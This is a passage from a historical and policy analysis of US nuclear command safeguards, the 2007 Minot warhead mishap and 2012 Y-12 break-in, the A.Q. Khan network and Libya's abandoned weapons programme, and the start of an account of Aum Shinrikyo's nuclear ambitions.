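The American system of nuclear locks and codes is much better documented publicly than the Soviet one, whose historians depend heavily on conflicting memoirs. Congress holds hearings on the American system, inspectors general publish reports, and archives have released old presidential orders. The public record includes two embarrassing failures. In 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing it, and in 2012 three peace activists broke into a site that stores uranium for weapons.

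### Locks, pairs, screening and codes

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) distinguishes safety measures, which prevent an accidental explosion or a release of plutonium, from security measures, which prevent people from reaching or using a weapon without authority. Four safeguards provide much of the protection against unauthorised use.

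The permissive action link protects against somebody who already has the weapon, such as a thief, an allied unit or an American crew acting on its own. It grew out of concern about Europe, where the United States had placed large numbers of nuclear weapons by 1960, some of them with allied forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter were alarmed at how few Americans guarded the weapons from foreign crews. President Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. The following March, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (National Security Council, 1963) gave the programme top priority for money and engineers.

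Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon or complete a critical step alone, so a disturbed or disloyal insider needs an accomplice. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, studied how one person might cause an unauthorised explosion. They recommended both working in pairs and coded locks. The Air Force took up the rule around the end of the 1950s.

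Working in pairs is a weaker safeguard if the people are unreliable, so the armed services also screen them. Since the 1960s the Pentagon has run a personnel reliability programme for everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff keep monitoring people who pass the first check, and can remove them from nuclear duty for heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness or erratic behaviour. Screening is the main defence against the insider threat, the danger from people who already have authorised access.

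A launch order must carry codes that let the crew confirm it came from the proper authority, so the crew should not respond to a forged message or to an officer further up the chain who is acting without authorization. Pakistan later adopted versions of several of these measures.

The United States applied the locks unevenly. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands but not the long-range missiles at home. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the main land-based missile until officials had read a feasibility study. Missile submarines were the last to get locks. The Navy argued that they should be exempt because thieves could not reach a boat on patrol, and because a boat with locked missiles might be unable to retaliate if it lost contact with a destroyed capital. For three decades the Navy resolved the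 always/never problem in favour of "always", relying on discipline and the number of sailors needed for a launch to prevent unauthorised use.

In the early 1990s, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to look for ways a weapon might go off by accident or without authority. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed the committee's advice on submarines. The work finished in 1996 or 1997, about 34 years after Kennedy's order.

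### From the president to the launch crew

The order to use nuclear weapons comes from one person, the president. The Congressional Research Service gives the official account of what would follow a warning of attack. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide always close by carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if there is time, ask for an alternative. To give the order, the president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, the "biscuit". The order then goes to US Strategic Command, which directs the forces to carry it out.

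This depends on 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon is now replacing many of them. It also depends on speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that detection and the launch itself would take up enough of that time to leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

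None of the four safeguards constrains the president. Officials call the two halves of the always/never problem positive and negative control. Negative control, as Hays explains in *On the Precipice* (2026), means that no weapon can be used without explicit presidential authorisation, and an order from the president is by definition authorised. The codes establish who is giving the order but not whether it is wise. The two-person rule applies to the crews but not to the president, who needs nobody's agreement. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch.

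The law of armed conflict partly limits the president's power to order a nuclear strike. Officers must obey legal orders from competent authority, but a plainly disproportionate order may be illegal. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president would face no other legal barrier to using nuclear weapons first, since the United States has never promised not to.

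Both sides of the debate over sole authority accept that a president could not consult Congress while missiles were on the way. Critics say a first strike is different because the president would choose the moment and have time to consult. Some also want to give up the option of launching on warning, which would make a president wait for better information. The United States received several false alarms during the Cold War, and a president who had launched missiles in response to one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war.

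Defenders reply that a president is always free to wait, and that presidents and advisers today are unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. They argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" rather than debate.

The need for speed is a good reason to give a president sole authority over retaliation, but a poor reason to extend that authority to first use. The remaining argument for sole authority over first use is that it creates uncertainty. Allies under the American nuclear umbrella may feel safer, and enemies less safe, if a president can threaten to strike first without a congressional vote. But it also carries the risk that one person's judgement fails, which locks and codes cannot reduce. Bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 would restrict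 first use, adopt a no-first-use policy or, in one case, require the defence secretary to tell Congress before acting on a president's nuclear order if Congress has not declared war.

### Six warheads to Louisiana

In the summer of 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles in two racks of six, one under each wing.

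The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says that maintenance staff replaced one of the racks scheduled for a flight at the end of August with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily paperwork, so one rack on the crews' list still had its six warheads. Procedure required four groups to discover this before take-off.

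| Group | What it had to do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage crew | Check every weapon in the building before any other work began | Did not check properly, while the convoy crew was already hitching up the trailer |
| Convoy crew | Verify what the missiles contained before towing them | Did not verify |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the load before accepting it | Signed for it without checking |
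| Aircrew | Check every missile on both racks | One navigator looked at one missile, on the rack without warheads |

The bomber flew to Barksdale on 30 August, according to the Defense Science Board. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force, gives the date as 31 August. The bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. Then a crew arrived to unload it, followed the checklist and found the warheads.

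The two accounts differ over how many rules the people at Minot broke. Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons and no written duty to check the missiles, because the mission was supposed to be non-nuclear. The Defense Science Board found that a single checklist covered these missiles whatever they contained, and that some crews did not think "verify" meant physically looking. In either case, people who check for a warhead only when they already believe one is present will miss one they don't expect.

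Over the years the base had relaxed its own procedures. Crews should have spent about 45 minutes on the first inspection before starting other work, but they had begun doing both at once to save effort. Placards and orange cones had once marked the racks without warheads, but by 2007 the base used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring signatures and serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it still required them for the warheads of land-based missiles. It had also once banned storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, but Spencer and colleagues found no record of when the ban lapsed. Feaver's "paradox of control" describes these shortcuts fairly well, except that higher levels of command had loosened some of the rules.

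Inspectors did not notice any of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board inquiry, told Congress that inspections had narrowed so much that "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some inspections required a bomber unit to prepare only one aircraft. At a meeting at Minot in the spring of 2007, staff raised the possibility that someone could mistake a nuclear warhead for a non-nuclear one. Others at the meeting dismissed the concern because they thought there were too many safeguards for that to happen.

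The Air Force at first said nothing publicly, and an internal report included the words "No press interest anticipated". Service members leaked the story to the *Military Times*, which published it on 5 September. In the following months, four colonels lost their commands over the flight, and the Air Force disciplined others, but no generals.

A second mistake, made in 2006, then came to light. A military warehouse had sent Taiwan four classified nose-section parts for a nuclear missile instead of helicopter batteries. Taiwan reported the error in January 2007, but the US government took fourteen months to acknowledge it. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, no longer trusted the Air Force to investigate itself and gave the case to an admiral. The Air Force's civilian head and top general were forced out in 2008, and six other senior officers lost their jobs or received reprimands. The two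 incidents led to six major inquiries.

Most of them gave a similar explanation. When the Air Force abolished Strategic Air Command in 1992, it split the nuclear forces among commands with other priorities. Promotion went to people who fought in conventional wars, and commanders told troops at nuclear bases that they were in a "sunset business". The Defense Science Board noted that the Pentagon had received credible warnings of this decline for at least ten years and had done little about them.

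This diagnosis should be read with some care. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised the inquiry under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, for turning from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. The Air Force funded the work by Spencer and colleagues, and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman organised one of their two workshops. They also concede that nobody can rerun history to test a root cause. The worn-down procedures at Minot are documented, but the claim that low prestige caused them rests largely on interviews with people who had served in the nuclear force.

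The Air Force created Global Strike Command to bring its bombers and land-based missiles back under one headquarters, and set up a staff office in Washington for nuclear matters. The Defense Science Board had also recommended restoring signed custody records and separating nuclear from non-nuclear missiles in storage. Three and a half years after the flight, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*, the board found progress but also serious problems. Its next review was more favourable, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* quotes the review as calling the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined". In January 2014, however, the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. By June, an independent panel had reviewed the whole nuclear force for the Department of Defense (2014).

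### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American weapons. A theft there would bypass the hardest part of making a weapon, though the thief would still have to build one. The site expected to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the safest in the country.

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three people cut their way in and defaced the outside of the main uranium store. Liang (2012) described them in *Security Snafu* as an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists. They did not get into the building, and they surrendered to the first officer who arrived.

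The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which took a month, found "multiple system failures on several levels", some of them in maintenance. Managers had allowed a large backlog of broken security equipment to develop, including one important device that had been out of service for about six months. They classed such repairs as less than critical, and testers checked only that equipment sent a signal, not that all of it worked. Guards were supposed to compensate for broken equipment by going to look in person.

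The guards had grown complacent. Alarms sounded at once, but false alarms were so frequent that people had come to expect little from them. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who often arrived at night unannounced. The first officer to reach the intruders did not secure the scene and let them walk around and take things out of their bags.

One company ran the site and its security equipment, and another supplied the guards. The guard company had raised many concerns about a new security system and recommended delaying parts of it, but the other company's project manager deferred many of these concerns as later improvements. Federal officials could see the backlog in a daily report. They told the inspectors that, under a new approach to managing contractors, they could no longer step in once the company had identified a fault and put a stopgap in place.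 Their favourable reports to Washington relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and senior officials had regarded Y-12 as one of the better sites.

After the break-in, the government temporarily suspended nuclear operations, put the guards under the company that ran the site and told that company to explain why it should keep its contract. Repairs began within a day. A month later, inspectors testing the guard force found a copy of the next day's security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* on that episode again pointed to problems in how the government supervised its contractors.

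### When layers fail together

Both failures fit Scott Sagan's argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear close calls. He wrote that organisations running complex, dangerous systems will sooner or later have serious accidents, however many safeguards they add. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied how small faults combine in unexpected ways, and added that organisations learn badly from mistakes because the people involved have reasons to hide them. Other researchers disagreed, pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where training, a strong safety culture and backup systems seem to keep accidents very rare.

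The dispute is about whether backups are independent. If four unconnected checks each miss an error one time in a hundred, all four will miss the same error only once in a hundred million times. But if the same belief leads all four groups to skip the check, the chance of failure is the chance that the belief is wrong. In a later article on nuclear security, Sagan described three ways adding layers can backfire. One fault can disable several layers at once, people can relax because they expect somebody else to catch the problem, and an organisation that feels safer can take more risks.

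At both sites, people neglected some safeguards because they relied on others. All four groups at Minot believed the missiles were harmless, and participants in the spring 2007 meeting had treated the number of safeguards as a reason not to worry about any of them. At Y-12, officials tolerated broken equipment because they expected guards to make up for it, but the guards were used to false alarms.

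Neither failure led to an explosion or the loss of a weapon or uranium. A crew that followed its checklist found the warheads, so one safeguard did work. The Air Force's chief of staff said that the public was never in danger, and the Defense Science Board described the harm as "limited to impact on confidence and careers". The intruders at Y-12 never reached any uranium, and in 2015 a federal appeals court overturned their sabotage convictions because the government had not shown that they had interfered with national defence.

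This is a better defence of operational control than of custody. The mistakes at Minot were all failures of custody. Nobody sent a launch order or tried to use a warhead, so the episode did not test the codes and locks. For about a day and a half, the Air Force did not know where six of its warheads were, and they stayed safe partly because no potential thief knew their location. The Defense Science Board warned that the failings behind the flight could have had "much more serious consequences". Similarly, the intruders at Y-12 wanted to protest, and the officer who met them was not ready for anyone more dangerous.

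### The failsafe reviews

Since the Kirkpatrick committee, no outside panel had examined the whole American system for this kind of weakness until Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022. The act called for an independent study, modelled on the Kirkpatrick review, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, command networks and warning systems. NTI, which had campaigned for the study, was especially worried about cyberattacks and false warnings, and advocates now want such reviews to cover artificial intelligence as well. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, defines failsafe measures as those that prevent the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. He says they could include guardrails around the president's sole authority.

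The public knows very little about the result. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives none of the recommendations. The details may stay secret for a long time, as many from the earlier review have. The Kirkpatrick committee produced more than 50 steps, by Andreasen's count, and the government has released the committee's report only with large parts blacked out. Outsiders can trace the submarine locks through later Pentagon documents, but they cannot tell what became of another idea the committee studied, a device to destroy a mistakenly launched missile in flight.

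This secrecy is easy to justify, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. It also means that citizens and most members of Congress have to take the government's word that it has fixed the weaknesses. In June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general finished a study of command and control after a nuclear attack, *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), but published only the title and a notice that no redacted version was available.

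## The Khan network and Libya's abandoned programme

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped Pakistan enrich uranium, ran the largest known private trade in nuclear technology, which evaded inspectors and export controls for nearly twenty years. He sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and also gave Libya documents on weapon design. Only Libya later surrendered its purchases and opened its sites to foreign experts, so its programme is the best evidence of how far a country can get towards a nuclear weapon by buying technology it cannot make itself.

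### From buyer to seller

Khan was born in British India in 1936, moved to Pakistan as a teenager and studied in Europe. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment consortium. His employers took him into a plant he had no clearance to visit, and in 1974 he spent 16 days translating centrifuge designs without supervision. That September, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

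Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost since he started the job. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, because they wanted to see what he would do. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in 1976. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The United States tried to persuade Pakistan to accept international safeguards at the plant, failed, and cut off aid in April 1979, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It eased the pressure after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan as an ally.

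Khan began selling in the mid-1980s. His laboratory was moving to a better centrifuge, which left him with surplus parts for the old one, and he reportedly started to order twice as much as Pakistan needed. The companies and middlemen who had supplied Pakistan could supply other countries too. Western intelligence services still thought of him as a buyer. By 1989, according to The New World, the CIA had learned of a 1987 sale to Iran, but its analysts thought it was an isolated case.

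Iran was the first customer, and by Laufer's account it received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies up to 1995. In late 1990 Khan apparently offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and declined. He may have made a similar offer to Syria. The sales to North Korea are the least certain. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, and Pakistan obtained missile technology from it, perhaps in exchange for enrichment equipment. Pakistan was short of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made barter attractive.

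On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted on his own initiative. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. The government has always maintained that it knew nothing, but there are reasons to doubt this. Military staff from the laboratory travelled with Khan to North Korea, and in 1999 the government published an advertisement listing enrichment equipment for export. Khan also claimed that a former army chief knew about the North Korean exchange, which the general denied. If officers helped Khan, the trade was only partly private, and export laws could have done little about it inside Pakistan. Otherwise, Khan was an insider threat on a very large scale, which is one reason outsiders worry about the security of Pakistan's own weapons.

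### What Libya bought

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969. In 1970 he sent his deputy to China to try to buy a nuclear weapon, but failed. Over the next three decades, Libya tried to acquire the means to make one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs these attempts from documents, samples, interviews and Libya's own statements.

| Years | What happened | Result |
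| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1980s to 1992 | A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians to develop a centrifuge | No working machine |
| 1984 | Khan offered enrichment technology | Libya declined, judging it too demanding |
| 1986 | Libya bought a plant for processing uranium | Partly assembled, never operated |
| 1989–91 | Libya made a first deal with Khan | Information but no complete centrifuges |
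| 1995–97 | Libya went back to Khan | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more |
| 2000–02 | Technicians ran one centrifuge and began installing three small groups | Libya moved the equipment before any group was complete |
| 2000–03 | Libya ordered a far larger plant and later doubled the order | Parts arrived from December 2002, but no complete machines |

The last order was by far the network's largest. In *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts the price at $100 million to $200 million. Libya was to receive a complete, ready-to-run enrichment plant that could produce enough uranium for several weapons a year. Intermediaries supplied the goods and subcontracted the manufacturing. The IAEA lists companies and other entities in thirteen countries. Laufer reports that a Malaysian manufacturer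 later said it had misunderstood what its parts were for.

Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980. Inspectors knew about a Soviet-built research reactor near Tripoli, but Libya failed to report its uranium imports, its work on enrichment or the small amount of plutonium it had separated. As in Iraq before 1991, the inspectors were checking a declaration that left out the weapons programme.

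Gaddafi's commitment to the bomb was uneven. Braut-Hegghammer describes the programme as a hedge that one faction of the regime wanted and another saw as an obstacle to better relations with the West. In 1997, the year of Khan's first large delivery, Gaddafi was also signalling that he would settle the dispute over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for which Libya was under UN sanctions.

### The seizure of the BBC China

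In March 2003, as the United States and Britain were invading Iraq, Gaddafi's intelligence chief and his son Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reconstructs the secret talks from interviews with nine former officials. Through the spring and summer, the Libyans made demands but avoided promising to allow inspections. In September, Gaddafi told the CIA's negotiator, Steve Kappes, that he wanted to "clean the file", but he grew angry when inspections came up.

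By then American and British agents had penetrated Khan's network. That autumn they learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts towards Libya. With German and Italian consent, the ship put in at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 3 October, and officials removed five containers. Four days later a British officer showed the Libyans the evidence. They agreed to a visit by American and British experts that month but did not disclose everything. On a second visit, in December, they admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and revealed the design documents from Khan.

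The final dispute was over the wording of Libya's announcement. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to state publicly that it had weapons programmes and would dismantle them under verification, and they rejected two drafts that described the decision as mere compliance with treaties. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December. The next day Libya's foreign minister made the announcement, and Gaddafi endorsed it in writing.

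American and British teams took the most sensitive equipment out by air in January 2004 and the bulkier items by sea in March. The search of the BBC China at Taranto had missed a container of centrifuge parts, which turned up in Libya in March. Libya reported it to the Americans and the IAEA.

By the time Gaddafi agreed to disarm, sanctions had been squeezing Libya's oil industry for years, and Libya had already offered to discuss its weapons in the 1990s. Officials in the Bush administration credited the Iraq war for his decision, and Saddam Hussein's capture, three days before the last round of talks, probably did put pressure on the Libyans. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, in which Braut-Hegghammer draws on interviews with Libyan officials, supporters of the deal expected an economic revival and Western help. The regime also wanted a security guarantee but did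 not get one. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's hardest worries was that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising against him.

Western states intervened militarily in Libya in 2011, and Gaddafi fell. Before he fell, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". The disarmament agreement ended Libya's nuclear weapons programme, but what followed gave other governments a reason to refuse similar offers.

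### Equipment that stayed in its crates

In their first assessments, in 2003, American officials called Libya's programme "much further advanced" than they had expected, and one described it as "enormous". In 2005 a US commission on intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler". Both descriptions have some basis, since the officials were judging Libya's impressive purchases and the commission was judging what Libya had done with them.

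The IAEA's conclusions are closer to the commission's. Libya said that it had never enriched uranium and had done no work on the weapon documents. The inspectors found no sign of weapons development and judged that Libya could not have designed or made the parts of a weapon. On some points they had to rely heavily on what Libya told them. They called Libya's account of its centrifuge work before 1992 "not inconsistent" with their findings, a phrase the agency uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but nothing credible against it. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya first dated its dealings with Khan to 1995 and admitted to the 1984 meeting only after members of the network had contradicted it.

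Estimates of how close Libya came vary. IAEA inspectors thought the plant was three or four years from starting up. Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she considers clearly unrealistic. In 2013 she wrote that the programme was "rapidly approaching the operational stage", but after further archival research and fieldwork she concluded that it "never even got close".

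Braut-Hegghammer's later account, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), is mostly about people. During the 1970s Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions, and his regime could not educate enough scientists and engineers. She writes that Libyan scientists often did not turn up for work and that the regime could hardly dismiss them, because it had nobody to replace them. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody could repair it, and staff left other equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

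Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, cites the same unopened crates in support of a broader theory. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they needed about 17 years. The work should have become faster as nuclear know-how spread, and Hymans thinks bad management is the main reason it did not. Building a bomb requires large numbers of specialists to cooperate and to report problems honestly, and they do neither when a ruler drives them with threats and bribes. In Iraq in 1987, the head of the centrifuge team privately thought he needed two years to build a first machine, but he was afraid of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, and told him it would take one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the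 machine failed on its first test run.

Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot get from a document, so even good management cannot supply it quickly. Libya had the drawings, the manuals and, for about a decade, a foreign expert, but it produced no working centrifuge in that time. Even after Khan delivered assembled machines in 1997, the technicians did not run one successfully until October 2000. The IAEA was alarmed that the network held much of its sensitive information, including material on weapon design, in electronic form, which anyone can copy. Copying a file does not transfer the experience of the people who wrote it, though Allison and Herzog think artificial intelligence may supply some of what is missing.

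Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer, who are often cited together, disagree about what goes wrong in weapons programmes. Hymans blames rulers who interfere too much. Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam and Gaddafi mostly left their scientists alone, understood little of the work and heard only good news. Hymans also argues that Iraq's programme had "crumbled from within" by 1991, whereas Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was starting to make progress after a reorganisation, and that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

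*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of the book behind Hymans's article. In one, Gaurav Kampani agrees with her on the first point. Saddam kept his distance from the scientists between 1981 and 1987, and they achieved little in those years. Kampani gives more weight to Iraq's shortage of technicians and its weak industry, and asks why the same government managed to produce missiles and chemical weapons. In another review, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China had the kind of regime that should have failed, yet both built the bomb quickly. He also thinks Hymans was too quick to dismiss the simpler possibility that some leaders wanted the bomb more than others.

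The evidence from Libya fits the argument about weak institutions better than the one about meddling. Libya had too few scientists, and its state barely functioned. The programme does not seem to have failed because anyone terrorised the scientists.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite export controls and American pressure. Pakistan scores poorly on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses to identify countries likely to fail, yet it produced enough HEU for a weapon about ten years after setting up a new laboratory.

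Khan accounts for some of the difference. Libya bought designs from a stranger, whereas Pakistan recruited a man who had worked on the machines and knew the suppliers personally. Bhutto gave him control of enrichment and largely left him to it, the kind of autonomy Hymans recommends. Pakistan also had a second group of specialists at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's rival, which developed the country's first generation of weapons. Starting early helped too, because in the 1970s Pakistan could buy from European companies that already supplied Urenco. Hymans dates serious enforcement of export controls to the 1990s.

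North Korea is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 2012 Hymans cited it as a badly run programme that could bungle even the supposedly easy steps, since its first test, in 2006, had fizzled and its second, in 2009, had not worked properly. But North Korea then carried out four more tests, and the last, in September 2017, was far more powerful than any before it. Poor management may well have delayed the North Korean bomb, but it did not prevent it.

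North Korea had some advantages that Libya lacked. It could produce plutonium in its own reactor, so it never depended entirely on Khan, and it had China as a patron when others applied pressure. It was also more determined. In 1994 it agreed to restrain its nuclear work in return for substantial American aid, then secretly expanded its enrichment programme. Gaddafi pursued the bomb half-heartedly and gave it up when something else looked more valuable, whereas the North Korean government accepted decades of poverty and isolation to keep its programme. This supports Fuhrmann's point about resolve. A government willing to wait can still finish such a programme even if controls and incompetence delay it by years.

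### Rules written after the network

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules bind only its members, so Khan's associates could place orders in countries with weak laws or none. In April 2004 the UN Security Council closed this legal gap with Resolution 1540. It obliges every UN member to secure weapons-related materials, make it a crime for private persons and groups to spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and enact and enforce effective export controls.

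The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, targets shipments in transit. It is voluntary and has no powers of its own. Member governments agree to use their existing laws to stop suspicious cargoes, name contact officials and hold joint exercises. Tobey, who had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, writes that before the initiative American officials had often tracked illicit shipments but failed to stop them because diplomacy was too slow.

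The administration presented the seizure of the BBC China as the initiative's first success. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that catching the ship "had almost nothing to do with that program", while Kappes credited the initiative with getting it into harbour. Tobey concludes that the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative, but was easier because Germany and Italy had joined it. Diplomacy could speed up an interception, but intelligence was needed to identify the ship.

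Allison and Herzog write that the discoveries about Khan and Libya also prompted a less visible change, as governments started combining trade, shipping and network data to find illicit buyers. They observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts, each following a crisis.

Enforcement remains the weak part of Resolution 1540, which leaves it to national officials. The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution relies largely on governments' reports about their own compliance. A country can pass the required law without training customs officers to recognise dual-use items or prosecuting anyone who ships them illegally.

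North Korea was under stronger scrutiny from a UN panel of experts, which had investigated sanctions violations since 2009 and published its findings. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April, though the sanctions are still legally in force. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team that October, and it has published reports since 2025. But it has no UN mandate, and governments that dislike its findings can dismiss them as the work of North Korea's opponents. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, voted for the sanctions but has since bought weapons from North Korea. Its participation in illicit trade is now a bigger problem than officials' failure to detect such trade.

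### How much the controls achieved

The network's long survival supports the argument that the controls failed. Dutch intelligence suspected Khan in the early 1970s, the CIA knew about his first foreign sale by 1989, and he was still operating in 2003. Some of this delay was deliberate. Tenet explained that acting on the first evidence might have removed only the top of the network and let the rest regrow, so the CIA kept watching to find all of it. Tobey defends the handling of Libya but acknowledges that Iran clearly benefited from the trade.

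Tobey also makes the best case for the other side, arguing that export controls raised Libya's costs and risks, forced it to use inferior suppliers and kept some technology out of its reach altogether. The IAEA's history largely supports him. Libya spent heavily on deliveries that never made up a complete plant, and told inspectors that the information from its first deal with Khan had not been worth the price. According to Braut-Hegghammer's 2013 account, however, that deal failed because UN sanctions over Lockerbie prevented delivery. In either case, Libya lost several years that the network could not quickly make up.

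Hymans would reply that Libya was going to fail with or without the controls. He notes that weapons programmes began to slow down at least twenty years before the controls became strict. But in Libya's case the effect of the controls is hard to separate from the effect of its lack of skilled people. A lawful supplier of an enrichment plant could have sent engineers to build it, train the operators and make repairs, while Khan's intermediaries only shipped the equipment. The controls had left Libya with suppliers of this kind, which is partly why its lack of skilled people mattered so much. The network was reportedly preparing to help with those shortcomings too when the seizure of the BBC China exposed it, so Libya's earlier delays gave Western intelligence time to act.

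The same controls would do less against a country with capable engineers of its own. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how countries had developed the centrifuge and found that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped them, according to MIT News. Iran had a stronger state and more advanced nuclear infrastructure than Libya. It built its first enrichment machines to Khan's design, and its programme continued after his network ended.

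## Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the trade in stolen material

Khan's known customers were all governments. The two non-state groups that tried hardest to get nuclear weapons were Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, and al-Qaeda. Both had money, educated recruits and somewhere safe to work, but there is no evidence that either ever obtained weapons-usable material. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that no other group had shown the same commitment. The study drew on open sources, some of them unreliable and contradictory, so much of what follows is less certain than the history of Libya's programme, which inspectors could check on site.

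### A cult preparing for Armageddon

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, started out teaching yoga and meditation and turned to violence after the group did badly in Japan's 1990 general election. He preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive it. He once predicted an American nuclear strike in 1996. According to RAND, leaders like Asahara want to trigger the apocalypse because they think their salvation depends on fighting in it. The threat of retaliation would hardly have deterred him.

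The cult recruited scientists and engineers, and Japan's strong legal protection of religious organisations limited state interference. Aum first tried to buy a nuclear weapon in Russia, where the economy was collapsing and security at nuclear sites was reportedly lax. Its members made contact with senior officials and scientists, but nobody sold them one. They then considered building a weapon and looked into mining uranium in Australia, but this also failed.

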